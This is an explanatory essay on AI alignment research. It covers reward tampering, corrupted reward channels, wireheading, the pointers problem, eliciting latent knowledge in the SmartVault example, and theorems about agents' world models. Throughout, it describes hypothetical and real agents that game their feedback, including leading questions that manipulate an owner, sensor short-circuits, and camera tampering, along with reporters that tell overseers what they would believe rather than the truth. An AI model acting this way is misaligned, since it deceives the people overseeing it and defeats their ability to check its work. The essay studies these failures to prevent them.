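Suppose a household robot believes there is an 80% chance that its owner wants a leak fixed and a 20% chance that she wants the lawn mown. Its repairs succeed 60% of the time, and its mowing always succeeds. If it asks her a neutral question and does what she says, its expected utility is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.68$. But it could instead ask a leading question that always makes her say "mow the lawn".

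If the evidence rule treats her answer to the leading question as reliable, asking that question has an expected utility of 1, so the robot asks it. If the rule treats the answer as uninformative about what she wants, the robot remains 80% sure about the leak. The leading question then has an expected utility of only 0.48, so the robot asks the neutral one. A value learner is therefore free of this incentive only if its rule discounts evidence that the agent has manufactured.

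*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when certain types of agents have this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely.

### What the present utility function leaves unsolved

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) distinguishes reward maximisers from *observation-utility agents*. A reward maximiser tries to predict the reward it will receive, so it has a motive to tamper with whatever produces the reward. An observation-utility agent evaluates each predicted future with its current utility function, without predicting what that function will output later.

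An observation-utility agent avoids only some kinds of tampering. Suppose the tank machine could also rewire the counter that records its reward. A reward maximiser would do so. An observation-utility agent would score this plan 0, because it predicts that the gauge will still read "empty" and its current utility function assigns no value to that reading. But if the function takes the camera's picture as its input, the agent will still repaint the gauge. To make it fix the leak, the designer must also define the function on the states of the world in the agent's model, as Hibbard proposed.

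Someone still has to connect the function to the right part of the model. Demski's example is a system that learns what "building a bridge" means from labelled examples. If it learns to classify camera images, it can get a positive classification by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. Designers could add that trick to the training data as a negative example, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

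A classifier of modelled states should do better. It could reject an unfamiliar trick because the plan involves no physical bridge. If the system's model of physics changes, the classifier can be relearned from the same examples. But people labelled those examples, and the model includes that fact. The hypothesis "a situation that people labelled as a bridge in this training set" always fits the data at least as well as the intended concept. If people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 examples, the intended concept matches 990 of the labels and the labelling hypothesis matches all 1,000. Negative examples cannot rule out this hypothesis, because no example can be labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

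Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary cases as well, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. The system would have to describe its hypotheses in terms that people understand, which is a hard problem. A reader of the post found it frustrating that learning from modelled states comes with no guarantee, and suspected that a better theory of reference might make it work. Demski shared the intuition that it ought to work, but thought such failures call for a different feedback loop.

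A similar gap appears when the target is what people want. A designer has to define how much a person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Demski calls this the "hard problem of wireheading", and calls an agent's tampering with its own reward the easy problem. *Approval-directed* agents avoid the hard problem by taking whichever single action a person would most approve of, without making long-term plans to increase approval. But such an agent needs a trustworthy model of human judgement and has to compete with systems that plan ahead.

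### Corrupted reward channels

An agent with no wish to falsify its feedback can still receive false feedback. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action, and a reward for each state. They add a *corruption function* $C_s$, so that the agent in state $s$ observes

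$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big),$$

where $\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Where $C_s$ leaves its input unchanged, the agent sees the truth.

In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so it observes a reward of 1 there. In another, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect points by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. Standard methods allow for noise in the reward that averages out over time, but the error from a short circuit persists.

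Without any limit on the corruption, the agent can learn nothing useful from its rewards. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of worlds that the agent might be in, and suppose it includes every reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy $\pi$ after $t$ steps satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi', t).$$

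No policy can therefore be more than twice as good, by this measure, as the worst policy there is.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption function reverses the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$. The two worlds play the same role as the two owners who meant opposite things by "zib". If the best policy in a world earns $M$ and the worst earns $m$, the best policy in its mirror world earns $t - m$. The agent's regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to $M + (t - m) - t = M - m$, so one of them must be at least half of that. Choosing the world in which $M - m$ is largest gives the bound.

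With many states, an agent can miss more reward than the bound suggests. Suppose a robot can move between any of ten rooms and observes a reward of 0 in all of them. The only true reward might be in the room it visits least, where it spends at most a tenth of its time. The robot would then miss at least 90% of the available reward, and no policy can guarantee a better result than moving at random.

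### Why good intentions are not enough

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are plentiful. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. For any number of corruptible states and any $q$ of at least 2, they constructed a set of worlds in which both agents end up with nearly the worst possible regret.

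In one example, a Bayesian agent chooses among ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. It knows that at most two of these figures are wrong, but not which. If it considers corruption unlikely, it will settle in the room that shows 1.0. But the true reward there might be 0.1, and the true reward in the room that shows 0.1 might be 1.0. This is consistent with what the agent knows, since only two figures would be wrong. The agent would then lose 0.9 at every step, forever, compared with staying in the best room. Revisiting the rooms would not reveal the error, because the agent would observe the same ten figures.

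The tank machine avoided this problem because its model described what repainting does to a gauge. The Bayesian agent also pursues the intended goal, but it cannot find out which readings are false. The theorem describes the worst case, so the agent's average loss may be small if such worlds are rare. But corruption that inflates a reward does the most harm in the states an optimiser will seek out, as it did in the lagoon.

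Ordinary methods failed in simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01 to 0.03. A version that chose its actions more randomly averaged a true reward of at most 0.11, while quantilising agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.77, with large differences between runs. Everitt and colleagues did not simulate the Bayesian agent or the remedy they recommend.

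### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the observed reward is too high, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat{R}_s(s')$ about the reward of a state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. For example, if a robot observes too high a reward when it stands in the shower, it can ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile.

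Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. An agent with decoupled feedback receives information about both rewards in each state, and both times it indicates that they are 0 and 1. This could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

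Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can observe that state's reward from some state known to be free of corruption.
- It can observe that state's reward from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest possible number of corrupt states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt, at least three of five reports about the shower are correct. When the agent can learn the true rewards, the theorem guarantees that the Bayesian agent's average regret per step falls to zero in the long run, but not that it falls quickly. With ten states, three actions and an expected journey of at most three steps between any two states, the proven upper bound on the average learning time is about 8.7 million steps. That figure is for an agent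 that explores at random, and a better explorer should need far fewer steps.

These conditions also help to settle a dispute about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the true reward by watching a person who knows it. Some researchers argued that such an agent is safe because it treats its observations only as evidence and so has no reason to corrupt them. Others thought it was as vulnerable as any reward maximiser. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot in one of two rooms whose sensor, in the second room, always shows the person choosing to stay. Half the time, the robot and the person end up in the first room anyway. She might want to stay and fail half the time, or she might want to leave and succeed half the time while the sensor misreports her choice. The robot can't tell which is true from anything it observes in the first room. If it thinks sensor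 faults are unlikely, it will stay in the second room permanently, even if she wants to leave.

Careful human evaluations, given after the agent returns to a trusted laboratory, could meet the first condition. Stories about what people value could meet the second, because an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources.

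The vote assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. This fits a short circuit in the shower, which corrupts only the reports the robot receives there. But if the robot's owner is mistaken about the value of showers, she will be mistaken in every room, and the reports will agree on the wrong answer. The boat's two biased instruments had the same limitation, since their agreement did not show that either was right.

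A delusion box also breaks the assumption, because it moves with the agent and, once switched on, may give it false reports in every state. Taking the majority of reports then cannot correct the errors. The theory also assumes that the agent always sees correctly which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open both the problem of corruption that the agent can influence and the problem of an agent that mistakes its state.

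In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues returned to agents that can influence their own rewards. They used causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions affect other variables and its goals, to work out when tampering becomes an *instrumental goal*, one the agent pursues because it helps with another goal. They distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs (as in repainting the gauge), and described design principles against each. Together, these principles can prevent both kinds of tampering from being instrumental goals.

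## Specifying a target known only as a hidden cause

An agent whose utility function is defined on the states in its model has no reason to use a delusion box, but somebody still has to specify which states are good. Usually they can do this only with examples, and the examples reach the agent as sensory data. Suppose a teacher wants a machine to fetch strawberries, so she holds objects up to its webcam and says which are strawberries. As Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* explains, she means that something which caused the picture is a strawberry. The machine may instead learn that a certain pattern of pixels is a strawberry, and it could then achieve its goal by putting a photograph in front of the webcam. (Arbital was an online reference site with many articles on AI alignment.)

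Telling the machine to care about causes isn't enough to specify the target, because the teacher's decision to hold up a strawberry is also a cause of the picture. Like the labelling hypothesis in Demski's bridge example, that decision fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept does.

### A test with apricots

In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, turned this problem into a test for learning algorithms. An agent must put an apricot on a plate. Latent variables $E_1, \dots, E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1$ is 1 if a real apricot is on the plate. The agent never observes these variables. It receives sense data $S$, such as a camera image, and a reward $R$ from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot.

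During training, limits on the agent's actions keep some of the variables, $E_{m+1}, \dots, E_n$, at zero. These variables stand for things like plastic apricots and seized buttons. While they are zero, $R = E_1$. The experimenter then relaxes the limits, and some non-zero values of these variables produce a reward more easily, without an apricot. Yudkowsky expects an agent trained by current methods to switch to the easier rewards. To pass the test, it would have to keep pursuing $E_1$.

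The training data cannot determine which goal the agent learns. Suppose the environment has only $E_1$ and three frozen variables, each either 0 or 1. That makes 16 possible states, but only two appear in training. A goal that marks each state as good or bad can mark the other 14 in any way, so $2^{14}$, or 16,384, different goals fit the data perfectly. Which one the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

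Yudkowsky adds conditions that prevent an agent from passing for the wrong reason. If some part of $S$ matched $E_1$ whatever the agent did, an agent that cared only about that part would still produce real apricots. But it would have learned a sensory goal, and would fail once it could put a screen in front of the camera. The agent must therefore become able to break the link between its sense data and $E_1$. The same applies to any extra signal $Q$ that warns of interference with the reward. The agent must also get better at producing apricots as its range of actions grows, which rules out switching off its learning.

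Yudkowsky suggested two approaches. One is to identify $E_1$ as a cause of the sense data while the agent is still passive, using the statistics of causal models. The other is to train the agent not to tamper by repeatedly giving it new ways to cheat, first with the warning signal and then without it. He thought training was easier to try but less likely to solve the underlying problem. If an intruder interfered with the reward button, Yudkowsky would trust an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal more than one that had only learned not to interfere.

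*Half-baked idea*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, offers a rough way to find the right causes. A machine that sees animals on a camera would note how they move, then look for the simplest adequate model of the world containing the most objects that move like that. Because the world contains many more animals than the camera's screen shows, the model should favour real ones. The post leaves open how to limit the model's complexity, and without a limit the model could include any number of such objects. One reader objected that the machine might find the chosen properties in atoms or individual cells, and that the method leaves too much work to whoever specifies the properties.

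### Values that depend on latent variables

The apricot test assumes that the environment contains the variable its designer has in mind. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) drops that assumption. Wentworth represents a person as a Bayesian agent who maximises the expected value of $u(X)$, where $X$ stands for the variables in her model of the world. Few of these variables are observations. She cares about trees and other people, which she infers from the light that reaches her eyes, and she cares about their actual condition rather than her estimate of it. She can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy, even though she will never find out.

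She can act on such values herself, because expected utility requires only beliefs about the hidden variables. The difficulty arises when another agent tries to help her, because it has to work out what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to the variables in her model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Sometimes nothing corresponds to them. For example, she might want ghosts to be happy, and not merely want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, a helper cannot make them happy, and convincing her that they are happy would not give her what she wanted.

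A person's behaviour reveals only some of her values. Suppose her utility is $f(x) + g(y)$, where $y$ is the welfare of strangers she can't affect. Then $g$ adds the same amount to the value of every action open to her, so she would behave identically whatever $g$ was. But a powerful helper might be able to affect those strangers, and would then need to know $g$.

The helper could show her pictures of possible worlds and ask her to rank them. In Wentworth's example, she gives a low rank to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The helper concludes that killings should stay out of the news. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but she would have to predict their consequences, and some actions might not fit her model at all. Someone from before modern science could not represent a plan involving genetic engineering.

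### When the model is revised

A helper that relies on a person's model of the world will share its errors, but if it uses a better model, the inputs to her utility function may not exist in that model. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a fluid, caloric, which could flow between objects but never be created or destroyed. Someone who believed this and wanted plenty of caloric in her bedroom would lose little when physicists abandoned the theory, since thermal energy warms a bedroom just as well. But if she wanted to own a tenth of the world's fixed stock of caloric, she would have a harder problem. Friction produces heat, so there is no fixed stock, and the new physics doesn't determine which goal should replace hers.

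Abram Demski replied to Wentworth that nobody should impose a translation between models from outside, because how to handle such cases is itself a matter of the preferences of the person being helped. She would want the helper to use her prior as well as her utility function. If the helper believed the moon was made of blue cheese and she didn't trust that belief, she wouldn't want it to act on the belief, even if it understood her goals perfectly. If she did trust the helper's better model, a helper that started from her prior would trust it too. Since real people's beliefs are often poor, Demski means the prior they would endorse on reflection, including their views on what to do about ghosts. This is a good answer to the question of who should decide, but it gives the helper more to learn, because people's endorsed prior is no more observable than their utility function.

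Some latent variables may not refer to anything beyond the observations. The statistician Brian Everitt argued in 1984, in a passage quoted by *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), that a latent variable never contains more than the observed variables and the model do. "Verbal ability" is then shorthand for the correlations between certain tests, though he allowed that such shorthand can be very useful. On this view, a school that wants to raise verbal ability beyond what the tests measure has to decide what it means by the term. The argument is much less convincing for physical objects. Whether the stone in a vault is a diamond affects what would happen if someone tried to cut glass with it, even if nobody ever tries.

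### The diamond in the SmartVault

The best-known version of the problem, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), concerns such a diamond. The diamond is kept in the SmartVault, a building with many sensors and devices that protect it from theft. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the devices herself, so an AI system operates them for her. A learned *predictor* takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

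Some of these plans will be too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system learns to fool them. They start from the fact that the predictor must account for the tampering to predict correctly what the camera will show. In that sense it already contains the information that the diamond is gone, and the aim is to make it report this to the owner.

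The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the training answers for scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and reports what that part contains. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

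| Scene | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Present | Present | Present | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief covers the lens with a crude photograph and takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Gone | Gone | Present | No |

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state and $v(z)$ the predicted video together with the actions. The direct translator computes some function $f(z)$, and the human simulator computes $h(v(z))$, a person's conclusion from what she sees. In every training scene

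$$f(z) = h(v(z)),$$

so both reporters have the same training error, and more scenes of the same kind cannot separate them. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, the human simulator fits better, as the labelling hypothesis did for bridges. The system would then have a reason to choose plans that fool people, since the reporter would confirm that all was well.

The two owners who meant opposite things by "zib" were harder to tell apart than the two reporters, because the owners produced the same data in every situation. A single correctly labelled scene with a perfect fake would distinguish the reporters, but people can't label such a scene correctly from the video.

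### Letting someone else hide the diamond

One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

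Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more careful observer. It reasons with human concepts as thoroughly as it can, so it checks all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. It makes no more training errors than the direct translator, because the operator can use only tricks that people can understand. When the AI system later corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that nobody knows, the reporter finds nothing wrong and answers that the diamond is safe.

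This shows that training could produce a dishonest reporter, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues reject any method if they can imagine a plausible way for it to fail, because they want one that will still work for systems far more capable than people. A less demanding standard would leave more methods open, such as a penalty on computing time. This might favour honesty because the direct translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to reason through a person's whole model. The penalty could fail if the human reasoning needed in training was easy, but Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than their earlier ones and left open whether well-chosen training questions could overcome it.

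### What a capable agent must know

Any such method relies on the agent having the relevant knowledge in the first place. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules don't change. The agent receives a goal made up of at most $n$ steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

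$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.7 and $n$ is 100, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a vault door locks 70% of the time when the agent presses a button. The agent must press the button 100 times, and first commits to the door locking either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A perfect agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 69 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 70. The value of $k$ at which it switches shows how reliably the door locks, even if the agent has no explicit table of probabilities. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned this probability. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even from agents that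 failed completely at some goals.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), a later version of the paper, suggests that the theorem could help when an agent knows more about the world than its supervisors do. But the theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment. In the SmartVault, every observation would then include the diamond's true location, leaving no hidden cause to identify. According to the paper, it isn't clear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about latent variables.

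The method also requires the questioner to already be able to specify goals in terms of states. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that in this line of work, the researcher gives the agent an explicit task and infers the agent's model from how its choices change with the task. The vault's owner cannot specify a task about the diamond in this way until she knows which states of the agent's model contain it, which is what she wanted to find out.

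*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random. The theorem then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to true states, and an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. For the goals in the proof, moving at random is good enough after the first choice, so the agent only has to know which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An owner who can judge only what her camera shows sets goals about observations.

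Weaker conclusions hold for goals about observations. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers an agent that bets on what it would observe after a given series of actions. If its bets are good on average, its memory must distinguish any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Suppose a jeweller's test would tell the diamond from the fake. If one history calls for a confident bet that the stone will pass and another for a confident bet that it will fail, an agent that bets well on such tests cannot treat the two stones as the same. But if no test in the agent's training distinguishes the stones, the agent need not distinguish them either.

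Simple bets reveal little about the agent's beliefs, since it makes the same choice whether it thinks the stone has a 60% or a 90% chance of passing. Nayebi shows that a questioner can recover the probability by also offering lotteries with known odds and seeing which the agent prefers. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no betting errors, the average squared error is at most 0.0025, which corresponds to an error of about five percentage points. The owner could therefore ask whether the stone would pass the jeweller's test, which helps as long as the jeweller is harder to fool than the camera.

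Nayebi also proves that if two agents do well on the same tests and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, they must divide up histories in the same way, so their memories match except for the labels. If a person and a capable machine face similar tests, the machine is therefore more likely to have something corresponding to the person's idea of a diamond. The owner still has to discover which of the machine's internal states that is.

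### Concepts that survive translation

The theorem most relevant to translating between models comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, provided that his accounts for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can have this guarantee exactly when her variable meets two conditions:

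- *Mediation*: once the variable is known, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to determine the variable.

They call such a variable a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. A sample from either end of the container reveals it, and once it is known, the motions of the molecules at one end provide almost no further information about those at the other.

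The proof is short. Bob's variable must contain everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, or they would still be related after he had taken it into account. Alice can determine her variable from either of them, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable. If Alice's variable must be a function of whichever he chooses, it must be a function of each alone, which is redundancy.

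The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

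This partly answers the pointers problem, because it identifies concepts that any adequate model must be able to express. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such concepts are common in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the right concepts, and researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks. But natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. The theorem also proves that a translation exists but does not specify which of Bob's variables to use or how to combine them.

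Tampering causes a further problem. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the pictures from two cameras in the vault, and a perfect fake looks the same as the diamond in both. Neither picture determines whether the diamond is there, so its presence is not a natural latent of the two pictures. Each picture does reveal whether the cameras show a diamond, which is the concept the owner wanted to avoid. The diamond's presence could be a natural latent only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ were quantities that a fake would change, such as the results of two physical tests on the stone.

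### Training with better and worse judges

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a more practical approach to language models. It cites experiments in which models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and others that found information about truth in models' internal activity without labelled examples. These results suggest that models often contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. The method trains a model with evaluators of varying reliability and tells it how reliable the current one is. Once deployed, the model is asked to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

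A model may learn from its training data how answers should change as evaluation improves, which it could not learn from a single standard of evaluation. But it still has to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator in the data. Suppose the evaluators in the SmartVault spent a minute, an hour or a week on each scene. The model could extend the pattern by reporting the truth, or by reporting what a person with unlimited time and today's knowledge of physics would conclude. The two answers would differ for the attack on the transistors, which none of the evaluators could have recognised.
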